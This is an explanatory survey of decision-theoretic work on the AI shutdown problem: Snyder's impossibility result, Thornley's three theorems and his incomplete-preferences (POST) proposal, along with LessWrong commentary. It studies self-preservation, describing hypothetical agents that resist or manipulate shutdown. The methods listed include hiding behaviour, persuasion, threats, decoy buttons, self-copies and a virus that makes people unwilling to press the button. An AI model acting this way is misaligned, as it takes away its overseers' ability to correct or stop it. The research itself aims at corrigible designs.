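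A commenter on the LessWrong post applied the war example to shutdown. A win for Northland stands for the agent staying on. Sending the courier to Northland stands for acting in a way that looks dangerous, which will probably lead people to shut the agent down, and sending him to Southland stands for acting safe. A bet on Northland is a long project that is useful only if the agent keeps running, and a bet on Southland is work that people can interrupt without loss. The fee is what the agent loses by looking dangerous while doing interruptible work, or by reassuring people about a long project.

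The agent's options then form a cycle. An agent that looks dangerous does better with interruptible work than with a long project. But it could do that work while looking safe and avoid the drawbacks of looking dangerous. Once it looks safe, it does better with a long project. It could then run the long project while looking dangerous and avoid the effort of reassuring people.

The exact numbers do not matter because, as Snyder points out, one can build a similar case for any utility function that ranks at least one outcome above another. Even if the agent distinguishes only a good outcome from a bad one, lotteries between the two provide all the utilities in between.

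### Which condition existing designs give up

An agent that simply maximises the expected value of $U$ always makes sane pure bets, but it violates weak indifference. In the war, it prefers NS at 0.8 to SS at 0.1, although SS is better whoever wins, because visiting Northland makes its bet on Southland likely to succeed. In the library, it talks to the librarians because that is worth 100 books on average and cataloguing is worth 70.

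Armstrong's utility indifference method violates sane pure bets. Snyder's condition is about $U_N$, but Armstrong's agent maximises the combined function, and the correction term makes it rank actions only by how well they turn out if nobody presses the button. If a win for Northland stands for nobody pressing the button, the agent scores NN at 1.0, SN at 0.9, SS at 0.0 and NS at −0.1. This ranking satisfies weak indifference, but it places NN above NS even though NS has the same odds and is worth eight times as much.

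Snyder shows how bad such bets can get. Suppose the agent wants as many paperclips as possible to exist in a year's time. It can bet on its own shutdown inside a container that will stay sealed for 364 days, so the bet cannot affect whether anyone presses the button. A researcher will have one extra paperclip made if nobody presses it, and a million destroyed if somebody does. The agent takes the bet no matter how likely a press is, because its correction term cancels out the loss of the million paperclips.

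In the paperclip bet, as in the two failures that Soares and colleagues found, the agent goes wrong because it acts as though nobody will ever press the button. The same mistake would affect everyday planning, so the library agent would sort crates all morning even if it was almost certain to be shut down at noon. Thornley makes this complaint about Armstrong's and Holtman's agents, which also act as if they were certain to stay on. If Thornley is right about Holtman's agents, Holtman's design also fails to satisfy sane pure bets.

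### What the result leaves open

The proof shows that any solution to the shutdown problem must break at least one of the two conditions in some situation or have circular preferences. It does not show that the problem is unsolvable, and an agent may never encounter such a situation. Snyder suggested looking for designs that break a condition in clear and limited ways, so that the agent stays safe and any waste stays within known bounds. Utility indifference does not meet this standard, because there is no limit to how bad a bet the agent will accept.

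An agent that makes poor bets about its own shutdown is less useful than it could be, but an agent that violates weak indifference may make sacrifices to influence the shutdown button. This is a reason to give up sane pure bets rather than weak indifference, provided the losses from the poor bets are small.

Giving the agent incomplete preferences does not by itself avoid the impossibility result. The proof does not assume Completeness, since each of its four steps follows directly from one of Snyder's conditions. An agent with a preferential gap at one of the steps avoids the cycle, but only by violating the condition that requires a preference there.

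One could also reject weak indifference and require only a simpler condition, that the agent be indifferent between two actions if they are equally good given shutdown and equally good given no shutdown. Snyder calls this the intuitive indifference condition and proves that it leads to the same problem. In the library example, talking to the librarians gives a 10% chance of shutdown, with 10 books if it happens and 110 if it doesn't. Suppose a third option has the same chance of shutdown but yields 20 books or 120, as if the librarians had changed their minds unprompted. By sane pure bets, the agent prefers this third option to talking. By the intuitive condition, it is indifferent between the third option and ordinary cataloguing, because they differ only in the chance of shutdown. So, if its preferences are transitive, the agent prefers cataloguing to talking, as weak indifference also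 requires.

One commenter asked how to construct this third option. The argument requires only that the agent would have preferences about such an option if offered it, even if the option isn't actually available. That is a reasonable requirement, since the conditions are supposed to hold in every situation.

### Objections to the conditions

Several commenters on the post doubted that either condition was worth having. The commenter who had restated the war example in terms of shutdown objected to sane pure bets with the example of an AI that uses medicine to make people more intelligent. The AI can run careful studies, or it can release a virus that works sooner but makes people love the AI and never want to shut it down. If the chance that someone presses the shutdown button is close to zero either way, sane pure bets favours the virus. This is a good objection to the condition as a description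 of safe behaviour, because two actions can leave the button equally unlikely to be pressed even when only one of them tampers with the people who might press it.

The commenter's remedy was close to Taylor's causal indifference, but it used fixed weights, chosen in advance, for the button being pressed and not pressed. It also gives up sane pure bets, because the weights don't change with the actual probability of shutdown.

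Another suggestion was to have the AI care only about what happens while it is switched on. Snyder replied that such an AI would bet a million dollars against one cent that nobody would press its button. The commenter accepted this but was less troubled by it, because they didn't want an AI with a shutdown button to plan for what happens after a press. Snyder agreed that the two conditions did not settle the question of corrigibility, but still thought it undesirable that the right bets could make an AI waste any amount of utility.

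The most damaging objection to weak indifference came from a commenter, who remarked in a single line that shutdown can be evidence of low utility. Suppose the library agent's day is equally likely to yield 10, 50 or 100 books, and the librarians press the button in the evening if it yields only 10. The average is then 10 books given a press and 75 given no press. By giving up one book, the agent could arrange for them to press it after a 50-book day as well. Every day would then yield one book fewer, but the averages would rise to 29 given a press and 99 given no press, because the 50-book days would have moved from one group to the other. Under weak indifference as Snyder states it, the agent would therefore give up a book to make its own shutdown more likely, which is the kind of sacrifice the condition was meant to rule out.

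Defining both conditions by what an action would cause, with and without shutdown, avoids this problem, but the impossibility remains. In the war, the payoff depends only on the bet, the fee and the winner, and who wins gives no further information about how well the agent has done, so the cycle is the same under either definition.

A different commenter proposed that the agent toss a coin between NS and SN. The coin toss is worth 0.8 on average and gives each country an even chance of winning. It avoids the problem in this case because neither condition ranks any of the four actions above it. But the preferences among the four are still circular, so an agent that had to choose one of them without randomizing would always prefer another.

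### Soares's assessment and later use

Soares, a judge, expected people to ask which condition each new proposal gives up and how it justifies doing so. He added that impossibility results have often revealed ways forward by showing which constraints matter.

Few writers seem to have used the result since. In June 2023, after a conversation with Soares, somebody asked on LessWrong whether one could money-pump a person who maximises welfare but never kills anyone with their bare hands. One answer to *What money pumps exist, if any, for deontologists* (2023) credits another post, apparently Snyder's. The answer describes a swindler who claims to have cursed the person to kill tomorrow and offers to lift the curse for a fee. A person who would pay anything to make the killing less likely will pay whatever the swindler asks. If the person is certain that they will never kill, the swindler can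 get them to bet any sum against one dollar that they won't, much like the agent with the paperclips.

Thornley made the most direct use of the result in his 2024 account of his own proposal, where he listed "Theorems like Audere's" among the issues still to address. He thought the challenge was surmountable but needed more work. He also took from it a wider project of working out what his principles imply, in case some of the implications are undesirable. His 2025 paper does not cite Snyder, but the agents it describes give up sane pure bets.

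## Elliott Thornley's three theorems

Snyder proved that two attractive conditions on an agent's preferences conflict. Thornley asked what leads a capable agent to interfere with its shutdown button. He proved that an agent with certain ordinary-looking features interferes whenever it cares whether anyone presses the button. He also argued that an agent that can tell better outcomes from worse ones will usually care, and that one that can plan ahead will often make sacrifices to interfere.

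Thornley reworked the first half of his contest entry into *The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems*. He later retitled the paper *The Shutdown Problem: An AI Engineering Puzzle for Decision Theorists*, and *Philosophical Studies* published it under that title.

### Constructive decision theory

The new title names the readers Thornley wanted. Decision theory traditionally has a descriptive branch, about how actual agents choose, and a normative branch, about how rational agents choose. Thornley presents constructive decision theory as a less familiar third branch. A descriptive theorist might ask whether a human librarian would give up ten books to keep a job, and a normative theorist whether that would be rational. In constructive decision theory, the designer of a library agent can ask which preferences to give it, and might choose some that would be strange in a person.

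Thornley concedes that the shutdown problem is more engineering than philosophy, but he thinks philosophers should work on it because it is important, interesting and suited to their skills. He regards the earlier technical papers, including the one by Soares and colleagues, as examples of constructive decision theory, a field he thinks needed more people.

### Leave, Prevent and Cause

Thornley gives MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, as an example of a machine that is easy to turn off. It does not understand that people can shut it down and has no way to stop them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. If an agent understands its shutdown button and can interfere with it, the outcome also depends on the agent's preferences. Designing agents that are safe but not very useful is not enough, because developers might build useful ones instead.

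The First Theorem is about a deliberately simple situation, in which the agent has three options:

- **Leave:** the agent leaves the button alone, and believes that the chance of a press is $g$.
- **Prevent:** the agent tries to prevent a press, which lowers the chance to $f$.
- **Cause:** the agent tries to cause a press, which raises the chance to $h$.

So $f < g < h$. At the next timestep, either somebody has pressed the button and the agent shuts down at once, or nobody has and it carries on. The agent's choice affects only the chance of a press, not how well things go with or without one.

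For example, suppose the library agent can send the librarians one message, which takes no time. If it sends nothing, the chance that they press the button is 50%. A reassuring message lowers the chance to 10%, and an alarming one raises it to 90%.

### Agents that care about the button

According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers staying on to being shut down will reliably choose Prevent in this situation, and an agent that prefers being shut down will reliably choose Cause. That may seem too obvious to need a proof. But it holds only for agents that meet certain conditions, and the proof makes it possible to list them. There are six:

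- **Option Set Independence:** the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what other lotteries are available.
- **Backward Induction:** the agent predicts what it would choose or get at the next timestep after each action, and uses these predictions to work out which lottery each action gives it.
- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** the agent is indifferent between two trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to influence the button. It may still care a great deal whether anyone presses it.
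- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it is also indifferent to moving probability from one to the other.
- **Transitivity:** the agent's weak preferences chain together, as they do in any agent that maximises expected utility.
- **Better Chances:** the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

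In the library example, Backward Induction means that the agent treats each option as a lottery between being shut down and staying on. Being shut down after a reassuring message differs from being shut down after silence only in that the agent sent a message, and it is indifferent to that. The same is true of staying on. The fourth condition extends this indifference from single trajectories to lotteries, so the agent can compare its options by their odds alone. It has a 90% chance of staying on if it reassures the librarians, 50% if it says nothing, and 10% if it alarms them. If it prefers staying on, Better Chances and Transitivity together imply that it prefers the option with the 90% chance, so it sends the reassuring message. If it prefers being shut down, the same reasoning leads it to send the alarming one.

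The theorem also needs a link between preference and behaviour, so Thornley assumes that if the agent prefers one available action to another, it reliably avoids the less preferred one.

When Thornley posted the paper on LessWrong, one commenter thought that the probability of a press was the wrong thing to look at. A good AI should make people less likely to press its button, by giving them no reason to. An AI told to keep the probability fixed might do something terrible, such as kill everyone and put a random number generator in charge of the button. Thornley agreed that a constant probability would be a bad aim in general. But he was concerned with situations where the agent can influence only the chance of shutdown, and there people want it to have no preference among the three options. The commenter found that this made more sense. (Thorstad has since objected to the First Theorem on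 other grounds.)

### Agents that tell outcomes apart

An agent could meet all six conditions and still be safe if it did not care whether anyone pressed its shutdown button. The Second Theorem shows that this is hard to arrange. If an agent satisfies Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness, and lacks a preference between X and Y, then it prefers any improvement on X to Y, and prefers Y to anything worse than X. The same is true with X and Y swapped.

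The proof takes only a few lines. Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so if the agent lacks a preference between X and Y, it must be indifferent. Write $X^+$ for a lottery the agent prefers to X, and $\sim$ for indifference. By Transitivity, preferences carry across indifference:

$$X^+ \succ X \text{ and } X \sim Y \text{, so } X^+ \succ Y$$

The argument for worse lotteries works the same way.

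Thornley shows why this matters with an agent trained to discover facts. Its trajectory can be short or long, and in either case it can discover between 0 and 5 facts. To be useful, it should at least prefer more facts to fewer when trajectories are equally long. There are six possible short trajectories and six long ones, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long trajectory.

Suppose the agent is indifferent between a short trajectory with 5 facts and a long one with 2. It prefers a long trajectory with 3 facts to a long one with 2, so it must also prefer the long one with 3 to the short one with 5. Likewise, it must prefer the short one to a long trajectory with only 1 fact. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short trajectory and at most one long trajectory. This means it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs and must have one in at least 30. In those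 cases, by the First Theorem, the agent has a reason to influence the button.

The share of ties shrinks as the agent makes finer distinctions. If it can discover anything from 0 to 100 facts, there are 10,201 pairs and at most 101 ties, or about 1%. These figures count possible pairs, not the situations an agent is likely to meet, so they do not give the probability that an agent will interfere. Thornley calls his example "unduly precise", since a useful agent only needs to prefer more facts in most cases. But an agent with many preferences between trajectories of the same length will also have many between trajectories of different lengths.

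### Agents that plan ahead

In the First Theorem, the agent can interfere with the button without using any resources. Real interference usually takes time and energy that the agent could have used to pursue its goal. The Third Theorem shows why Thornley does not want to rely on this to deter the agent.

The theorem represents how much the agent achieves at each timestep as a number. For example, ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ means that the fact-finding agent discovers 6 facts at the first timestep and 2 at the second, then shuts down at the third because somebody presses the button. The theorem again assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. It also assumes Pareto Indifference, which means that the agent is indifferent between two trajectories if it achieves the same amount at each timestep in both and any button press comes at the same time.

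The new idea is patience. An agent is minimally patient if, in at least one case, it would accept less now for the sake of more later. More exactly, take a trajectory in which the agent achieves $x$ at one timestep and $y$ at a later one, and hold everything else in it fixed. For at least one such trajectory, a minimally patient agent has both of the following preferences, for some sacrifice $s > 0$ and some numbers $m$ and $n$:

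$$\langle x - s,\ y + ms \rangle \succ \langle x,\ y \rangle \succ \langle x + s,\ y - ns \rangle$$

On the left, the agent would give up $s$ now to gain $ms$ later. On the right, it would turn down an extra $s$ now if taking it meant losing $ns$ later.

Suppose, for example, that the fact-finding agent would discover 10 facts at each of two timesteps, written ⟨10, 10⟩. It prefers ⟨8, 14⟩ to this, because it would give up 2 facts now for 4 more later. It also prefers ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨12, 6⟩. Now compare ⟨10, 10⟩ with ⟨10, shutdown⟩, in which somebody presses the button at the second timestep. By Completeness, there are three possibilities:

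- **The agent prefers to carry on.** It prefers ⟨8, 14⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩, and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨8, 14⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, so it would give up 2 facts now to avoid being shut down.
- **The agent prefers to be shut down.** It prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩, and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨12, 6⟩. So it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨12, 6⟩, and would give up 2 facts now to be shut down.
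- **The agent is indifferent.** Both conclusions follow, since preferences carry across indifference.

The sacrifice can be much larger. Suppose the agent will be shut down at the second timestep without interference. It can spend the first timestep either discovering facts or preventing the shutdown. If it prevents the shutdown, it will discover 101 facts at the second timestep. Suppose also that the agent does not care about an extra timestep in which it discovers nothing.

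In Thornley's own example, a fact discovered at the next timestep counts half as much to the agent as one discovered now. The 101 later facts are therefore worth 50.5 present ones, and the agent would give up 50 facts to prevent the shutdown. It would give up 90 if later facts counted nine-tenths as much, and 100 if they counted the same.

A designer could instead make the agent impatient by training it with rewards that shrink quickly over time. If later facts count only a tenth as much, the agent would give up at most 10 facts to prevent the shutdown. But it would also choose 11 facts now over 100 at the next timestep, which is a poor way to do research. The theorem is about how much an agent would be willing to give up to interfere, not how much it would actually have to give up. Thornley therefore thinks the main question for this approach is whether people can always make interference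 require more than the agent is willing to give up.

### What the theorems add to the earlier results

Soares and colleagues proved their 2015 results for agents that maximise expected utility, while Thornley's theorems cover a wider class. The First Theorem does not require complete preferences, and the other two require neither Better Chances nor any other rule for how the agent compares gambles. His theorems may therefore still apply to an agent that escapes the 2015 results because it does not maximise expected utility. The earlier results also cover only an agent's incentives, whereas the First Theorem sets out when an agent will act on them. Thornley's results also reveal two trade-offs, since finer distinctions and greater patience each make an agent more useful but make it harder to ensure that the agent can be shut down safely.

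His subject is narrower in one respect, because he sets aside the parts of corrigibility that go beyond shutdown. A LessWrong commenter thought it was unclear what shutdown means if an agent can create other agents that keep running afterwards. Thornley agreed that this was a further difficulty and pointed to a part of his contest entry where he had tried to solve it.

Another commenter wrote that the Second Theorem was a well-known and easy result that Thornley had made hard to follow. They said it only required treating options as interchangeable whenever the agent is indifferent between them. They summed up the Third Theorem as follows: if an agent will ever give something up now to gain later, then by Completeness it sees staying on as either a gain or a loss, and will also give something up to influence whether it stays on. They also thought the post was trying to reach both newcomers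 to AI safety and mathematical readers.

Thornley answered that his main audience was academic philosophers and decision theorists, who are often the same people. He said the detail helps in the search for solutions, and that thinking about results like the Second and Third Theorems first made him suspect that incomplete preferences might help. The critic replied that the work had then "done its job". The criticism seems fair about the difficulty of the proofs. But a one-sentence version of the argument makes its assumptions easy to overlook, and Thornley was looking for one to drop.

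### Which condition to drop

Thornley argues that people can be sure an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button only if they are sure it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. If they are only 70% confident that it does, they can be at most 70% confident that it will leave the button alone. He therefore asks, for each condition, whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether violating it would help keep the agent safe to shut down. He finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes.

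| Condition | Thornley's assessment |
| --- | --- |
| Backward Induction | An agent without it would not think even one timestep ahead, so it is hard to see how it could be useful. |
| Better Chances | Any minimally sensible action under uncertainty seems to require it. |
| Transitivity; Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | A useful agent could perhaps do without them, but it is hard to see how that would make it safer. |
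| Option Set Independence | Armstrong's indifference method violates it and shows some promise, but has the failures that Soares and colleagues found. |
| Patience | Less patience makes an agent less useful, and even a minimally patient agent will sometimes pay to interfere. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | A natural candidate, but training an agent to dislike interfering gives no real assurance. |
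| Completeness | Thornley was exploring this in separate work. |

The critic of the proofs also questioned the entry on Armstrong's method. They argued that until somebody presses the button, Armstrong's agent is a maximiser with an odd belief and therefore satisfies Option Set Independence. Thornley had given an example in which the condition fails. In a library version of it, the agent could catalogue 100 books in the afternoon. The correction makes being shut down worth 100 books, so the agent is indifferent between shutdown and cataloguing them. If a second crate arrives and the agent could catalogue 200, the correction rises to 200, and the agent now prefers being shut down to cataloguing 100.

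The two seem to be comparing different things. The agent's ranking of its first actions need not depend on what else is available, as the critic thought, but the value it places on being shut down does depend on what else it could have done. The critic had suspected that the correction term might introduce this kind of dependence.

Another commenter suggested a different correction, dividing the agent's utility by the chance that the agent stays on. If the chance of a press is 50%, an afternoon with 100 books counts as 200, so its expected value is 100. If the chance rises to 75%, the same afternoon counts as 400, and its expected value is still 100. The agent gains nothing by changing the odds, as long as a press is never certain. Thornley liked the idea but thought it resembled Armstrong's, and advised testing it against the objections from 2015. He also pointed out that nobody knows how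 to specify an agent's utility function precisely enough to build in such a correction, which was one reason he preferred to look for conditions on preferences and a way to train agents to meet them.

Completeness stands out on the list because Thornley uses it in both the Second and Third Theorems. *What's hard about the shutdown problem*, a forum post from around the same time, makes a related argument that the behaviour people want from such an agent already implies incomplete preferences. Thornley commented that he had tried to say something similar with the Second Theorem.

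However, the theorems do not quite prove that a useful agent that is safe to shut down must have incomplete preferences. They show that an agent with complete preferences that also meets the other conditions will often have reason to interfere. The stronger claim follows only if every useful agent meets those other conditions. Thornley himself allows that a useful agent might violate Transitivity, so dropping Completeness is one of several ways to avoid the problem.

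### Agents that follow instructions

All of this would be unnecessary if developers could build an agent that always does what people want, since such an agent would shut down on request. Thornley sets this option aside because it has proved difficult. Human preferences are complicated, and engineers have little idea what goes on inside the systems they train today. He also argues that a shutdown button would be useful even if alignment partly succeeds. An agent might faithfully pursue what people wanted when they trained it, but people might later change their minds. With a working button, they could shut the agent down and build a new one.

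A commenter on LessWrong suggested the more modest goal of training the agent to follow instructions, including the instruction to shut down. Guessing what one person means by a request is much easier than working out what all of humanity wants for all time. The commenter added that the agent should describe its plan and ask for approval before doing anything with a large impact.

Thornley expected that developers would probably train the first AIs with general human-level abilities in this way, and agreed that an agent that really followed instructions would be safe to shut down. But he thought the hard part was making instruction-following the agent's ultimate goal, since an agent can understand instructions perfectly without having that goal. The commenter agreed that this was hard but thought that having a goal that is easier to specify was still progress. If training only partly succeeded,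 people might notice in time and tell the agent to shut down. That would work only if the agent still obeyed the shutdown instruction despite its flawed training.

### Training an agent to leave the button alone

The most obvious remedy is to train an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Such an agent would violate Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem would not apply to it. Thornley gives two reasons not to rely on this remedy.

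One problem is that the aversion may not be general enough. Suppose developers give the agent less reward whenever it blocks somebody's way to the button, until it reliably lets people through. A powerful agent could still prevent a press in many other ways. It could hide behaviour that people would object to, talk them out of pressing the button, make threats or promises, install a decoy button, get other agents to block the real one, or create versions of itself that ignore it. Developers could train against each of these and still not know whether the agent had learned a general aversion or only a list of forbidden methods. If it had only learned a list, it might find a method that nobody had thought of. The Third Theorem makes this more worrying, because a patient agent may be willing to give up a lot to find one.

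The aversion may also be too weak. Suppose that leaving the button alone is worth 1,000 facts to the fact-finding agent, and that in training it never has a chance to gain more than 500 by interfering. It will leave the button alone throughout training, and its developers may conclude that it is safe. If it later finds a way to gain 5,000 facts by staying on, it will interfere. Developers cannot yet measure the strength of an agent's aversions well enough to rule this out.

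Thornley concludes that a trained aversion can be at most part of the solution. His argument shows that people could not be confident such training had worked, not that it would fail, so better methods for examining what a model has learned would weaken the argument. It also applies to some extent to any safety property that developers try to train into an agent, including incomplete preferences, because they need to know whether the property will hold in new situations. But Thornley also objects specifically that there seems to be no simple rule for what counts as button manipulation, which makes an agent more likely to learn a list of special cases. A preference defined by something as simple as trajectory length might be easier to train reliably.

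## The proposal to give agents incomplete preferences

Thornley's Second and Third Theorems both assume Completeness, and he proposes to solve the shutdown problem by training agents that violate it. Such an agent has ordinary preferences between trajectories of the same length, so it can still work towards a goal, but it has a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths. Thornley calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST).

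If the library agent satisfied POST, it would prefer a long trajectory with 100 books to a long trajectory with 90. It would have no preference between a long trajectory with 100 books and a short one with 20, and increasing the 100 books to 1,000 would not change that. Everyday preferential gaps are more limited, but Thornley sees no reason why a gap should have a maximum size.

The proposal relies on the behavioural definition of preference, so an agent that lacks a preference between two options chooses between them at random. Thornley uses "preference" as a technical term because the shutdown problem is about what agents do. He does not claim that preference in the everyday sense is only a pattern of behaviour. The definition also gives developers a behaviour to train for. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a reward that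 encourages simple agents to vary their trajectory length.

### A third line of defence

Thornley expects developers to first try building agents that always do what people want, and training agents to dislike resisting shutdown. He supports both approaches and offers POST as a third line of defence in case they fail. They might fail because developers reward the wrong behaviour, or because the agent learns the wrong lesson from the right rewards or starts working against its training partway through.

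He thinks POST is less exposed to these problems because it is simpler. The other two targets depend on complicated facts about what people want. For example, avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance, but avoiding it by satisfying the user does not. POST refers only to trajectory length. It also allows almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, so it should keep an agent safe to shut down even if developers get the rest of its goals wrong.

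In the comments on the 2024 version of the proposal, a reviewer doubted that such conditions would seem simple or natural to an AI. Developers would train the agent in toy environments and rely on its training generalising to very different situations. If they could rely on that, the reviewer argued, they could train the agent to be honest instead. Thornley replied that his conditions are easier to reward accurately than honesty and give the agent less opportunity to learn goals that lead to deception. The reviewer answered that honesty is easy to reward too, if developers train only on easy cases and trust the agent to generalise.

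### How the proposal changed

In his 2023 contest entry, Thornley already proposed that agents have a preferential gap between any two trajectories in which the button is pressed at different times. He added two principles for choosing between lotteries, Stochastic Near-Dominance and Timestep Near-Dominance. He acknowledged that the proposal was somewhat complex and the training method speculative.

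The 2024 version, the Incomplete Preferences Proposal, had only POST and one principle for lotteries, Timestep Dominance. One lottery timestep-dominates another if it has at least as much expected utility given shutdown at each possible time, and more given shutdown at some time. The agent was supposed to prefer the dominant lottery. Developers would train the agent separately for each principle. Thornley had not settled how the agent should choose when neither lottery dominates.

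He later renamed the idea the POST-Agents Proposal and set it out in a May 2025 paper, which he has revised three times, most recently in July 2026. The main change is that the principle for lotteries, now called Neutrality, no longer needs separate training, because Thornley derives it from POST and conditions he expects capable agents to meet anyway. Thornley and colleagues also describe this derivation in a version of their paper on the experiments. The 2025 paper then extends Neutrality to a stronger condition, Neutrality+, which settles the choices Timestep Dominance left open.

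### From trajectories to lotteries

Real actions have uncertain results, so agents usually choose between lotteries. Thornley calls two lotteries "same-length" if they give some chance to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the chances are very different. A lottery with a 1% chance of a short trajectory and a 99% chance of a long one is therefore same-length with a lottery that has those odds reversed. He extends POST to a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL), which follows from POST and three other conditions:

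- **Negative Dominance:** if the agent prefers lottery X to lottery Y, it prefers at least one possible trajectory of X to at least one possible trajectory of Y.
- **Acyclicity:** the agent's preferences never form a circle.
- **Non-Arbitrariness:** if the agent has a preference between any two lotteries that share some but not all of their trajectory lengths, it also has one in the clearest cases. These are cases where one option is very likely to give a trajectory that the agent prefers, and certain not to give one that it likes less.

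Negative Dominance rules out preferences between lotteries that have no lengths in common, since the agent has no preference between any trajectory in one and any trajectory in the other. The other two conditions deal with lotteries that share only some lengths. Suppose the library agent could be in any of three equally likely situations, and that a two-thirds chance of a better trajectory is enough to make a clear case. The table shows how many books the agent catalogues in each situation under each of six options, and whether the trajectory is short or long.

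| Option | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3, short | 3, short | 3, short |
| B | 2, short | 2, short | 5, long |
| C | 1, short | 4, long | 4, long |
| D | 3, long | 3, long | 3, long |
| E | 5, short | 2, long | 2, long |
| F | 4, short | 4, short | 1, long |

Non-Arbitrariness implies that the agent prefers A to B, because A gives it one more book in the first two situations and it has no preference in the third, where the trajectories have different lengths. For similar reasons, it prefers B to C, C to D, D to E, E to F, and F to A. These preferences form a cycle, which Acyclicity rules out, so the agent cannot have any preferences between lotteries that share only some of their lengths. If a clear case requires a higher probability, the same argument works with more situations and options.

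The proposal does not depend on Non-Arbitrariness, the least familiar of the three conditions. Thornley thinks developers could also train for POSL directly, using the same method as for POST.

An agent with no preference between trajectory lengths chooses between them stochastically, but Thornley argues that this need not make a competent agent resist shutdown some of the time. For a competent agent, the choice between resisting and allowing shutdown is always between same-length lotteries, because it never rules out a trajectory length completely. If it did, no evidence could ever change its mind, and it would bet everything it had against that length for no gain. The two options therefore give different odds to the same possible lengths, so POSL allows the agent to prefer one to the other.

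### Why a neutral agent allows shutdown

The next step uses a condition called If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Suppose an ice cream shop offers you a free cone and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. You have no preference between any of the flavours. The shop offers to bias the wheel towards a flavour of your choice for a dollar. You would refuse, because you would be paying to change the odds of getting flavours between which you have no preference.

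Let X be a lottery over the options $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and Y a lottery over $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$, where each option is possible but not certain. According to ILPACS, if the agent lacks a preference between any two of the $X_i$, weakly prefers each $X_i$ to the corresponding $Y_i$, and strictly prefers at least one $X_i$ to its corresponding $Y_i$, then it prefers X to Y, whatever the probabilities are.

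Thornley expects ordinary training to produce this condition. If a robot sent for coffee finds two identical cups, its developers have no reason to care which it takes. It may therefore go on choosing at random. But if it bribes the barista to hand over the right-hand cup, it wastes its user's money, so the developers will train it not to do that.

ILPACS and POSL together imply Neutrality. Roughly, a neutral agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. More exactly, for two same-length lotteries X and Y, the agent reliably chooses X if it weakly prefers X to Y given each possible trajectory length and strictly prefers X given at least one.

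The proof starts by dividing each lottery by trajectory length, so that $X_1$ is what X offers given the shortest length, $X_2$ is what it offers given the next shortest, and so on. By POSL, the agent lacks a preference between any two of these parts of X, because their lengths differ. The lotteries meet the other requirements of ILPACS because X is at least as good as Y given every length and better given at least one. So the agent prefers X to Y.

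Thornley tests this on a badly mistrained agent that cares only about making paperclips. People want to shut it down. If it resists, using effort that could have made one paperclip, it will probably run for one more timestep and make two more paperclips.

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips given early shutdown | Paperclips given later shutdown | Expected paperclips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
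| Allow | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the actions separately for each trajectory length. If shutdown comes early, allowing it yields 1 paperclip and resisting yields none. If shutdown comes later, allowing it yields 3 and resisting yields 2. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the neutral agent allows it.

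Two more conditions extend this result to situations with many options. Maximality means that the agent never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and chooses stochastically among the rest. Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC) is a condition on the situation, and holds if every available way of resisting has a same-length way of allowing shutdown that the agent weakly prefers given each trajectory length and strictly prefers given at least one. A neutral agent that satisfies Maximality never resists shutdown where ReSIC holds. A parallel argument applies to causing shutdown.

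Thornley thinks ReSIC almost always holds, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goal. Thornley's Third Theorem also relies on interference using up resources, but there a patient agent with complete preferences resists unless it would lose more than it would gain. Any loss of resources is enough to deter a neutral agent, provided that resisting gives it no advantage given some particular trajectory length.

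### Making the agent useful

Neutrality leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose an agent's preferences between same-length trajectories depend only on its user's bank balance. It can add $1 to the account now, or make an investment that adds nothing now and $3 at the next timestep. There is a 1% chance of shutdown before the investment pays off. Taking the dollar is better if shutdown comes early, and investing is better if it comes later. Neutrality therefore does not settle the choice, but the agent is useful only if it invests.

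With Neutrality+, the agent does invest. Roughly, it maximises expected utility while ignoring the probabilities of the trajectory lengths. The agent has a utility function $u_l$ for each trajectory length $l$, and $X_l$ is what lottery X offers given that length. For two same-length lotteries with finitely many possible lengths, the agent reliably chooses X over Y if

$$\sum_l u_l(X_l) > \sum_l u_l(Y_l)$$

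An expected utility maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length given the action, but Neutrality+ omits these probabilities. If utility is measured in dollars for both lengths, taking the dollar gets a score of 1 if shutdown is early and 1 if it is later, for a total of 2. Investing gets 0 and 3, for a total of 3, so the agent invests.

These sums make sense only if a unit of utility is worth the same at every trajectory length. Within each length, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, including Completeness. This is compatible with POST, which requires gaps only between trajectories of different lengths. To compare utilities across lengths, he uses the Ramsey Yardstick, a condition inspired by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose the agent is indifferent between two gambles. One gives an even chance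 of a short trajectory with $1 or a long trajectory with nothing. The other gives an even chance of a short trajectory with nothing or a long trajectory with $1. An extra dollar then counts equally at both lengths. Developers set this exchange rate by choosing which gambles to train the agent to be indifferent between.

The proof of Neutrality+ uses two further conditions. One is Transitivity. The other is a version of Indifference Between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, in which the agent stays indifferent between two lotteries when each is mixed in the same way with a third. (The two lotteries must have the same probabilities for each trajectory length.) In the bank example, the proof works as follows:

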